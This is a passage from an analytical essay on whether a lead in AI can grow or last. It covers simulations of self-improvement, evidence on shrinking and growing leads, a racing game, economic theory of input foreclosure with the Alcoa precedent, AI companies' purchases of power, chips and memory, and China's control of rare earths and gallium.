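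The high success rates without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs. The policies also cost the follower nothing in the model. A real country with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to restrict the leader's supplies at all, and the leader could retaliate.

### What the percentages depend on

These shares partly reflect the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not the probability that AI leads to dominance. He drew *a*, the number that describes self-improvement, uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5. Five eighths of that range is positive, and in this model a positive *a* always makes the gap widen. So about 62% of the runs were certain to diverge, whatever the other numbers were.

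The value of a should have been positive in roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, and about 78% of those ended in a 100-fold gap. Only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative value did. The simulations are good evidence that self-improvement matters far more than anything else in the model, but they give no evidence about whether it will happen.

The upper limit of 0.5 also depends on a guess about how much of the leader's speed-up would survive copying by the follower. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. He then assumed that half of this progress would matter for overall quality and that a quarter of the speed-up would survive copying. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2. Positive values would then make up about 40% of the range, and most would be smaller.

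The model also leaves out ways of catching up that might become more effective as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if a follower copied more as it fell further behind, the lead would level off at some very large size instead of growing forever. He assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can control it, and he leaves out alliances and third countries.

### Evidence that current leads fade

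The largest American developers keep their best models closed, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind them. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is also a rough measure of the American lead.

A follower may be able to get close to a leader with a smaller budget. Magic, a small AI company, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight system, with about a fiftieth of the computation, for about $500,000. A base model is the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Magic still had to do the later stages that turn a base model into a useful product. A large company that found the same savings could also apply them to far more chips.

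Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation works only on models that the follower can use, so a leader could protect its best model by not releasing it, though this would mean forgoing sales of it.

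Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Customers can therefore get last year's best performance for a small fraction of last year's price, which limits what the leader can charge for anything but its newest models. But training a model that is better than the leader's can still be very expensive.

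The lead also passes from one firm to another. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), compared firms on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it pulled ahead. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and it took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both firms gained from the same advance, large-scale training in reasoning, and that Anthropic made it later. If so, OpenAI benefited from a major discovery for about a year before Anthropic used the same discovery to overtake it.

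This turnover is evidence about leads held by firms rather than states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so the United States kept its lead when the top position passed from one to the other.

DeepSeek's R1 model is better evidence that a country's lead can shrink, because it appeared to match leading American models in January 2025 despite US export controls. Sytsma cautions that although R1 closed a gap in capability, the gaps in infrastructure and use may have remained.

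### Evidence that leads could grow

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, since February 2026.

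One explanation for the sudden improvement is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in 2026 it may have fixed the problem and applied the human research accumulated in that time all at once, using computing power it could not exploit before. In that case, the improvement is mostly catching up and need not continue.

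Pretraining loss also measures only part of a lead. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss record. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models would have improved about half as fast as they did even if their pretraining loss had not changed. So a follower with a worse base model can make up some of the difference in later training.

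OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026 its AI agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

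These figures are good evidence that AI is taking over part of the work of improving AI, which a positive value of a would require. They show that OpenAI is getting faster, but its lead will grow only if it speeds up more than its rivals, which also have research agents. If the whole field speeds up together, Kokotajlo's argument implies that OpenAI's lead, measured in time, would shrink.

Companies also keep giving knowledge away. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss record shows competitors where the company stands. Pachocki judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing it anyway.

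So far, the evidence points more to short leads that change hands than to one lead that keeps growing. That could change if a developer's unreleased models moved steadily further ahead of its public ones. Rivals could not distil the unreleased models or buy access to them as research agents, while the developer could use them for its own research. A follower with less compute may also be unable to match the amount of research that a leader's agents do, since the median OpenAI researcher already used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026.

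### How belief in a lasting lead encourages racing

Governments have to decide how fast to develop AI before they know whether a lead would last. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this decision as a game between two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one, at which it puts less effort into reducing risk.

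The country that develops AGI first gets a benefit A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons or war.

When the rival is careful, accelerating raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but brings a loss of c. If the gain is greater than the loss, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries race even though both would be better off if neither did. If the loss is greater, neither country has a reason to accelerate while the other is careful. But each will still accelerate if it expects the other to, because it would then suffer the loss whether or not it accelerated.

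Suppose that A is 100, B is 60, x is 0.3 and c is 10. Accelerating gains a country 0.2 × 40, or 8, which is less than the cost, so mutual restraint can hold. Now suppose that the danger stays the same, but both governments come to believe that the leader's advantage will last and that the loser will get only 10. Accelerating then gains 0.2 × 90, or 18, which is more than the cost, so both countries race. Each can expect 45 from the race, compared with 55 if both had held back.

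Timing also affects the result. Abraham and colleagues extend the game over many rounds, any of which could bring AGI, and let countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because those returns then count for more. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival cheats, but the threat works only if the country can detect cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress the need for ways to verify what each side is doing.

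Followers may also benefit from the leader's efforts, which could reverse the incentive to race. If the follower's benefit (B) were greater than the leader's (A), each country would do better at the baseline pace whatever its rival did. Strong diffusion makes this more likely because it raises the follower's expected benefit. But governments act on the benefits they expect, so if two of them overestimate how long a lead would last, they may race and bear the extra danger even though neither could keep the advantage.

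## Can the leader take up the power, chips and memory that rivals need?

A leader that earns more than its rivals can spend the extra money on electricity, chips and memory. The hardware moat in Sytsma's model depends on the leader being able to do this. These purchases prolong a lead most when they also leave rivals short. Economists have worked out that a leader would pay to cause such shortages only under fairly narrow conditions. Most of what AI companies have bought so far appears to be for their own use.

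### Why a leader may outbid a newcomer

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist may pay more than a newcomer for the same asset, even if the newcomer would use it better. They wrote about patents, but the reasoning applies to anything a newcomer must have.

Suppose only one site has enough electricity for a large data centre, and nobody can enter the market without it. An established AI company will earn $100 billion over the life of the site if it keeps the market to itself. If a newcomer gets the site, competition will push prices down and each company will earn $35 billion. The newcomer will bid at most $35 billion. The established company would be willing to bid up to $65 billion, because that is what it would lose by letting the newcomer in. It can win with a bid just above $35 billion, and it gains from winning even if it leaves the site empty.

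If the leader would earn M alone and L in competition, and the newcomer would earn N, the leader can outbid the newcomer when M − L is greater than N, or equivalently, when M is greater than L + N. This condition often holds because competition usually lowers total profit. It fails if the newcomer would bring in enough new business. For example, if the leader would earn $100 billion alone and $40 billion in competition, keeping the newcomer out is worth $60 billion to the leader, and a newcomer that would earn $70 billion could outbid it.

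The argument also fails if there is a second site, because the leader would have to buy both, at a little over $35 billion each, and would spend more than $70 billion to protect $65 billion. Landowners who saw a company pay billions for an empty site would also have a strong reason to develop a third.

Buying up a site to keep a newcomer out also works poorly when several companies already share the market. Suppose that four companies earn $20 billion each, and that a fifth would reduce this to $14 billion each. Keeping the newcomer out is worth $6 billion to each of the four, but the site is worth $14 billion to the newcomer, so it could outbid any one of them. The four would lose $24 billion in total, so they could outbid the newcomer jointly, but an agreement to do so would invite prosecution as a cartel. AI is closer to this case than to a monopoly, since several developers compete at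 the frontier.

Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that a company could be certain of getting a patent if it spent enough on research. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny advantage lets the leader pre-empt its rival in such models. Reinganum argued in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that when invention depends partly on luck, a challenger may win because the monopolist is reluctant to replace its own profitable product. This objection matters less for a power station, because the highest bidder is certain to get it.

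*Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) showed that the result also depends on a ban on resale. If the winner can sell the patent, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. The monopolist may still end up owning the patent, but it has to buy it from the newcomer. Companies do resell power contracts and equipment orders, so a company that arrives late can often enter by buying them.

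### Making rivals pay more

A leader can also gain by making its rivals' inputs more expensive, even if those rivals stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. A large company usually loses more from predatory pricing than its victims do, because it sells more, and the later profits may never come. Higher input costs make rivals cut their output, so the leader can immediately raise its price or take more of the market.

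The leader often has to pay more for the input too. The strategy therefore pays only if the leader can raise its price by more than its own average cost goes up. Salop and Scheffman modelled one large company that competes with many small ones. If the small companies' cost of making one more unit rises by ΔC, the price at which the large company can sell its original output rises by:

ΔP = ΔC / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))

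Here s is the large company's market share, e is how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and f is how strongly the small companies expand when it does. (Economists call e and f elasticities. A value of 2 means that a 1% rise in price changes the quantity by 2%.)

Suppose that s is 0.6, e is 0.5 and f is 2, and that the strategy raises the small companies' costs by $10 a unit and the large company's own average cost by $4. The large company can then charge about $6.15 more, so it gains. If customers are more sensitive to price, so that e is 2, it can charge only about $2.86 more and loses money. An AI leader that already has long-term contracts at fixed prices is well placed to use this strategy, because a shortage would raise its costs less than those of a rival that still has to buy.

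In *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, Salop (2005) distinguished two reasons a company might buy too much of an input. It may want to drive other buyers away so that it can later pay suppliers less, which he calls predatory overbuying, or to raise its rivals' costs so that it can charge its own customers more. The company usually turns the extra input into products, but Salop adds that in unusual cases a company buys an input solely to deny it to rivals and then throws it away. In a presentation on how to judge such conduct, he listed the "warehousing" of inputs as the greatest concern.

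American courts make predatory overbuying hard to prove. *Predation by the Dominant Buyer* (Alderman and Blair, 2022) discusses a case in which the hardwood company Ross-Simmons accused its larger rival Weyerhaeuser of overbuying. In 2007 the Supreme Court decided that a plaintiff must show that the buyer paid so much for the input that it sold its own products at a loss, and that it would probably recover the losses later. Several AI companies lose money, so the second requirement would probably be harder to prove against them.

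### Alcoa's ore, rivers and smelters

The closest historical precedent is the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, which was the only American producer of new aluminium until 1941. Making a pound of aluminium took about ten kilowatt hours of electricity, and the current had to run day and night because the molten bath froze if it stopped. The cheapest electricity usually came from rivers, and a company could buy up the good sites for generating it.

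Alcoa's monopoly began with patents, the last of which expired in 1909. By 1895 it was also buying electricity under long contracts, at least three of which barred the power company from supplying other aluminium makers. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes Alcoa as having bought market power rather than electric power through such agreements, though Alcoa also needed the electricity. The US government sued in May 1912, and three weeks later Alcoa agreed to a court decree that struck down several of these restrictions, along with deals in which foreign producers had promised to limit their sales in the United States. Alcoa did not tell the government about some of its other restrictive power contracts, and a judge later accepted its explanation that it had forgotten them.

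After the decree, Alcoa remained the country's only aluminium producer, and its output rose from less than 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1939. In 1937 the government sued again and asked the court to break Alcoa up. It argued that Alcoa had bought bauxite (aluminium ore) and hydropower sites to keep them from others.

One of the disputed purchases shows how hard this was to prove. In 1924 the Uihlein brothers, who owned bauxite in British Guiana, discussed buying power from a new dam on the Saguenay River in Canada. They reached no deal, and that December they sold their bauxite to three buyers, including Alcoa. Seven months later Alcoa bought a nearby power site but never used it to make aluminium. The government saw the purchases as a plan to stop a competitor. Alcoa's chairman, Arthur Davis, said the brothers had told him they had already given up on aluminium, and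 the trial judge believed him.

On appeal, Judge Learned Hand rejected the government's case on raw materials and power in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945). He held that the purchases were innocent if they met Alcoa's future needs, or what Alcoa honestly believed those needs to be. Davis had testified for seven weeks, and Hand saw no good reason to overrule the judge who had watched him. Alcoa owned hydropower sites it did not fully use, but its output had grown so quickly that this was weak evidence of a plot. The bauxite figures were not very incriminating either. Alcoa had about 48% of the known high-grade bauxite in the United States, but it would have used this up in less than eight years, and deposits abroad were practically inexhaustible, according to *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Knox, 1950).

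Hand nevertheless ruled that Alcoa had monopolised the market illegally, because it had kept adding capacity before anyone else could enter. "Nothing compelled it to keep doubling and redoubling its capacity," he wrote. Any newcomer would have faced new plants run by experienced people who already knew the customers. Alcoa could lawfully hold a river it did not need but could not keep building smelters that it did use, because the government had to prove less to condemn the monopoly than to condemn the individual purchases. It had to show that Alcoa made the purchases only to exclude others, while for the monopoly it was enough to show that Alcoa had deliberately kept control of the market.

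Later authorities were more lenient about expansion. In 1980 the US Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint against DuPont, which had built capacity to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, ahead of demand.

Hand put off any decision about breaking up Alcoa, because the war had transformed the industry. By March 1944 the government owned plants that could make about 1,293 million pounds of aluminium a year, compared with 828 million for Alcoa's own plants. Congress wanted the government to dispose of them in a way that encouraged competition. Officials leased and sold most of the smelters that stayed in use to Reynolds, a foil maker that had opened its own smelters in 1941 with a government loan, and Kaiser, which was new to the industry. The officials cared more about creating competitors than about recovering the cost of the plants. Knox found that by 1950 Alcoa had 51% of American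 smelting capacity, Reynolds 31% and Kaiser 18%.

These companies needed electricity and ore as well as smelters. Knox's figures imply that about four fifths of their capacity ran mainly on power from two federal agencies, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville Power Administration. Kaiser bought 92% of its bauxite from Alcoa itself and was satisfied with this. Reynolds used ore from Arkansas and planned to use Marshall Plan funds to help mine about 40 million tons it had bought in Jamaica.

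Alcoa kept its market to itself for more than 30 years after its patents expired, so a company can hold an industry long after its original lead has gone. Scarce inputs probably explain only a small part of its dominance after 1912. Alcoa's size and experience deterred newcomers, and a tariff protected it against imports. Its monopoly ended when the government supplied rivals with factories and power, which few private competitors could have afforded.

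### What AI companies have bought

In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, which the *Financial Times* called the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company. According to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), a Texas supplier called OnePWR Solutions had ordered the machines from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, then took over the orders and the work of installing the generators.

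Anthropic should have the gas turbine generators covered by its $3.4 billion deal within two years, according to Hong (2026) in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*. The title of a Tom's Hardware article, *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*, suggests that a company placing a new order might wait much longer. Huang (2026), in *AI data-center expansion shifts focus to time-to-power*, reports that cloud companies increasingly care more about how soon they can get electricity than about what it costs.

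A company that owns generators still depends on others for fuel and for permission to run them. Hong reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, warned that data centres would increasingly compete for the same gas and pipelines, and that only some places allow on-site power. Local opposition is another obstacle. Elon Musk's xAI faces a lawsuit over the gas turbines at its Memphis site.

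OpenAI has made advance deals for chips and memory. In October 2025 it agreed to buy six gigawatts' worth of AI chips from AMD over several years, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as the purchases went ahead. That month it also signed preliminary agreements with the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, which aimed to increase monthly production to 900,000 wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. News reports at the time put that volume at up to 40% of the world's output of DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers.

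Supply agreements and AI orders had taken up about half of the available memory capacity by December 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*.

Suppliers are also investing in the other inputs needed to use their products. The Information reported in August 2026 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had taken stakes in firms that secure land and electricity. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) analysed how a company can raise its rivals' costs by owning a supplier they depend on. Nvidia could raise other chip designers' costs this way if the sites these firms secure accepted only Nvidia's chips. It has less reason to help one AI developer shut out the others, because a single dominant customer could demand lower prices.

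### A place in the queue for the grid

Most data centres still rely on the public grid, where companies compete for places in the queue to connect. Before a grid operator connects a large new user or power station, it must check whether its lines and substations have enough capacity and decide who will pay for any upgrades. Operators traditionally handled applications in the order they arrived. Applying cost little, so developers asked for more than they meant to build, sometimes in several places for the same project, and serious projects had to wait behind these speculative applications. A leader could in principle fill the queue in the best locations before its rivals applied.

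Regulators have made this harder. In 2023 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told grid operators to give priority to power stations that are ready to be built, to require larger deposits and proof of access to land, and to charge developers that drop out. Since November 2023, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has let the grid operator cancel a project's place in the queue if it misses its milestones. A 2025 Texas law requires users that want 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a study and to disclose duplicate requests.

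In the same year, the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the electricity they request, even if they don't use it. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Under rules like these, holding an unused place in the queue isn't much use for keeping rivals out, because the place is too expensive or too easily lost. But the rules favour companies that can afford the deposits and already have land, so a small newcomer may still end up behind a rich leader.

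### Do these deals shut rivals out?

Nothing in the reports of these deals resembles Alcoa's early contracts, in which power companies promised not to supply anyone else. Anthropic's original plan to buy electricity from OnePWR suggests that it wanted to use the power itself. But it has not said where it will use the generators, so outsiders cannot yet check whether it will run them all. If they stood idle for years while other companies waited, that would be good evidence of foreclosure.

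Anthropic's purchase is equal to about 0.1% of the United States' generating capacity, which is roughly 1,300 gigawatts. The effect on a rival that needs power quickly is larger than that share suggests, because the rival can use only equipment that suppliers can deliver soon. A purchase can make such a rival wait longer even if the buyer doesn't intend to hold it back.

AI buyers have taken a much larger share of the memory supply, but the clearest harm so far has been outside AI. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to each fall by about 14%. Small AI companies also have to pay more for memory, but they can probably absorb the increase more easily than makers of cheap phones.

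Advance orders can also create supply that followers later use. OpenAI's deal with AMD gave Nvidia's main challenger a large guaranteed customer, which could give other AI developers a stronger alternative to Nvidia. Caterpillar is seeking to make more large engines and turbines because of demand from data centres, according to Datacenter Dynamics. But new supply can take years to arrive. A new memory factory takes two or three years to build, which is long compared with current leads in AI, so a shortage could last longer than the lead it protects.

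A follower can get round some shortages by using batteries, building where power is available or training its models more efficiently. Some companies hope to put data centres in orbit. Minerals such as rare earths may be harder to replace, and a government can restrict their export.

An American company that outbids another American company for power does not limit China's electricity supply. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly 250 times what Anthropic bought, though much of it was solar and wind power that runs only part of the time. The US government puts pressure on China mainly through export controls on advanced chips. These do not require it to outbid anyone, but they work only as long as other chipmaking countries cooperate and China cannot make good enough chips of its own.

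### When the commitments become a burden

A company that reserves scarce inputs for years still has to pay for them even if its customers leave. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to computing and infrastructure. Hong reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and about $451.6 billion before 2030, with most of the rest running to 2045. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, a year's revenue would not quite cover the payments due in those 12 months. The payments due before 2030 average about $139 billion a year, roughly twice its current annual revenue, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has reserved.

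Shorter contracts carry less of this risk, but they cost more. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its operating loss in that quarter. It has tried to avoid this problem by reserving data centres early and buying chips later, when it has a better idea of how many it needs. This makes sense because data centres take longer to arrange but make up less of the total cost, and because chips lose value quickly. A company whose main aim was to keep chips from its rivals would buy them early instead.

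OnePWR has already shown that an early place in the queue is worth little to a company that cannot afford to keep it. If Anthropic alone ran into trouble, it could probably still sell its generators at a good price to someone on the waiting list. But if demand for AI fell generally, many companies would be selling at once, and followers that had waited could buy generators and data centres for less than the leaders paid, much as Kaiser entered the aluminium industry with smelters that the government had built for a war.

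## Can control of minerals shut rivals out?

A government can deny a mineral to its rivals without buying it if companies on its territory process most of the world's supply. It can require those companies to get export licences and then refuse to issue any. China has this power over several minerals used in chips, motors and weapons. A company could not easily do the same, because it would have to buy up the supply, and its own government could still overrule it.

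### Where control is tightest

Rare earths are 17 metals whose main use worldwide is in magnets. The strongest of these magnets go into electric cars, wind turbines, robots and missiles. A mine digs up the ore and concentrates it, a refinery separates the individual metals, and a factory makes the magnets. China's share of magnet making is much larger than its share of mining.

| Stage | China's share of the world total |
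|---|---|
| Reserves (deposits worth mining) | about half |
| Mining | 69% of all rare earths, about 60% of those used in magnets |
| Refining of magnet rare earths | more than 90% |
| Finished permanent magnets | almost 95% |

The shares of reserves and of all mining are calculated from data in the US Geological Survey's yearly summary (USGS 2026). The other shares come from the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026).

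Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but they are expensive to refine because their chemical similarity makes them hard to separate and the ore often contains radioactive thorium. A country can therefore have a large mine and still depend on foreign refineries. In 2021 the United States mined about 42,400 tons of rare earths but made only about 120 tons of refined compounds and metals, and companies exported nearly all the rest. By 2025 American plants were making 8,900 tons of these products.

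Know-how also protects the later stages. China banned the export of its refining technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. The IEA reports that only one company outside China sells the equipment for an important, heavily patented step in making magnets. It also says that company's equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese version.

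China's control of gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, is tighter still. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, puts China's share of newly produced gallium at 99%. The raw material is plentiful. Gallium is mostly a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore that Alcoa could not monopolise, and the world's bauxite contains more than a million tons of it, compared with yearly output of about 900 tons. But Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany all stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016. China can make 1,600 tons a year, far more than the world uses, so anyone who opens a new plant risks Chinese producers flooding the market.

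The United States has the advantage in very pure quartz, the material that matters most for ordinary silicon chips. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made from it, and the United States is the leading producer. The purest comes from Spruce Pine in North Carolina, and there is no economical substitute for most uses. In April 2025 China announced large deposits of its own, but early tests found them slightly less pure.

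Transformers and power cables need copper, which is harder for one country to control because the market is large and mines are spread over several continents. China has about half the world's copper smelting capacity, up from about 15% in 2005. The IEA expects copper supply to fall 25% short of demand by 2035, but a general shortage would raise costs for leaders and followers alike.

### How the pioneer lost rare earths

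The United States led in rare earth production long before China did. The Mountain Pass mine in California opened in the 1950s and grew quickly in the 1960s, when television makers wanted europium for colour screens. People called it "the hole in the ground dug by color television", according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation. The mine supplied most of the world's rare earths through the 1970s and 1980s.

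China began promoting its rare-earth industry in 1975 and gave exporters tax rebates from 1985. In 1990 it barred foreigners from owning rare-earth mines. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese output rose from 16,000 tons in 1990 to 73,000 in 2000, while output in the rest of the world fell from 44,000 to 16,000. China's share of world rare-earth mining reached 98% in 2009. The Mountain Pass mine in California had stopped mining in 2002 after a series of toxic waste spills, according to Science News Explores' *Rare-earth mining is dirty but key to a climate-friendlier future*.

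China now dominates rare earths even though the United States had a thirty-year lead, which counts against a simple first-mover account. China's rise looks more like that of Golder and Tellis's early market leaders, which entered after the pioneer and spent heavily to build the market. But timing and spending explain only part of it, because China also had low wages, weak environmental rules and clay deposits that are the cheapest source of some of the scarcer rare earths.

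The United States could have kept its mine and refineries open by paying more for their output. Before 2010, few people in government or business thought this was worth the money, because Chinese supplies were cheap and reliable.

### The export dispute of 2010

In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, saying it wanted to reduce pollution and illegal mining. That September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats in disputed waters, and Japan detained the captain. Reports soon followed that China had stopped all rare-earth shipments to Japan. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the metal, and peaked in 2011.

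The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against China in 2014. China dropped them the next year. By then, the website Gizmodo was calling the rare-earth weapon "a dud" in *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust*. Gholz and Hughes (2021) studied the episode in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* because economic pressure had seemed especially likely to work in this case. They found that buyers and sellers had adjusted in ways that kept the cost to Japan low.

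New mines were only a small part of the adjustment, though the Australian company Lynas expanded and Mountain Pass produced again from 2012 to 2015. Manufacturers did more by learning to use smaller amounts of rare earths. Alfaro and colleagues found a surge of patents outside China for ways to save or replace them, and carmakers such as Toyota and Honda announced such efforts as early as 2010.

Outside China, exports even grew faster in the industries that depended most on rare earths. An industry one standard deviation more sensitive to rare-earth supply than average had export growth 0.35 percentage points a year higher in 2010–2018, relative to the years before the dispute. In Alfaro and colleagues' model of world trade, restricting rare-earth exports brings China large gains and other countries considerable losses if technology stays fixed. If companies can direct their research towards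 using less of these minerals, other countries' losses almost disappear.

This is good evidence that a shortage drives innovation, but the shortage was temporary. Alfaro and colleagues attribute much of the later fall in prices to China relaxing its restrictions. Nobody knows how well manufacturers would have coped with a complete and permanent cut in supply.

The fall in prices also hurt the new producers. Mountain Pass's owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015 and the mine closed again. A new company, MP Materials, reopened it in 2018 with a Chinese mining company as a minority shareholder. Importers diversified mining, the easiest stage to replace, and China's share of it has fallen by about 30 percentage points since 2009. But China's share of magnet production has risen from about half to almost 95% over the past two decades.

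### China's controls since 2024

In December 2024 China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which improve high-performance magnets. In October it announced controls on five more, and on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths or rely on Chinese technology. The United States has long used a similar rule to control chips made abroad.

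Licences let officials choose which foreign factories get supplies, whereas the quotas of 2010 limited the total and left buyers to compete for it. Some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production after April 2025. The IEA found that in 2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

China suspended the October controls for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met, then extended the suspension by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. It did the same for the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

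| Control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Licences for five more, and for foreign products (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling goods with military uses to the US military (December 2024) | In force |

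*China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) confirms that the April licences still apply, though by the end of 2025 China had begun giving selected exporters general licences. The ban on military buyers also remains, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026).

The IEA estimates that the full rare-earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of everything made with the affected parts, so the loss would be smaller if factories found other supplies. By contrast, China gives up very little income by withholding gallium metal from American buyers, who imported only about $15 million of it in 2025.

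A ban on exports to a single country is hard to enforce, because buyers elsewhere can resell. American gallium imports more than doubled in 2025, even though China's ban on exports to the United States lasted until November, and the average price rose by only about 30%. In earlier years, the largest suppliers were Canada and Japan. Since China makes nearly all new gallium, much of what they sold probably came from China or from recycled scrap.

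China has mostly used its mineral controls to bargain, and it extended the latest suspensions while negotiating a trade deal with Washington. It is behind the United States in AI, and American controls restrict its access to advanced chips, so for now its mineral controls probably do more to limit an American lead than to create a Chinese one.

### How long it takes to find other supplies

Stockpiles work fastest, because a factory can use them the day a shipment fails to arrive, but they only give countries time to find another solution. The IEA estimates the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials at less than $900 million a year for all countries other than the dominant supplier.

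Substitution takes longer and usually makes the product worse. For example, carmakers can use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, but the motors would be about 30% heavier.

New mines take even longer. The National Mining Association, a lobby group that wants faster permits, says that opening a mine in the United States takes 29 years on average. Projects that start from a known deposit can be much quicker. Lynas began producing at its Malaysian refinery in 2013, six years after the government approved it. Around the time of the 2010 dispute, the US Government Accountability Office warned that rebuilding the whole American supply chain could take up to 15 years, which has proved about right. In 2025 the United States still imported all the heavy rare earths it used, such as dysprosium and terbium. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, counted at least five American companies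 developing refineries for them, but none had sustained commercial output.

Recycling will probably take the longest to help, because old magnets become available only when cars and turbines wear out. The IEA estimates recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35% by 2050.

Price is often a bigger obstacle than geology. Refineries outside the dominant country cost from 20% to more than 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. The market price can also collapse before a new plant opens. Neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the main mixture of magnet metals, averaged $124 a kilogram in 2022 and $69 in 2025.

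A price floor prevents a foreign rival from bankrupting a mine by selling cheaply. If a government guarantees the mine $100 a kilogram and the market pays $69, the government pays the other $31. Taxpayers may have to cover that difference for years.

### What governments bought in 2025 and 2026

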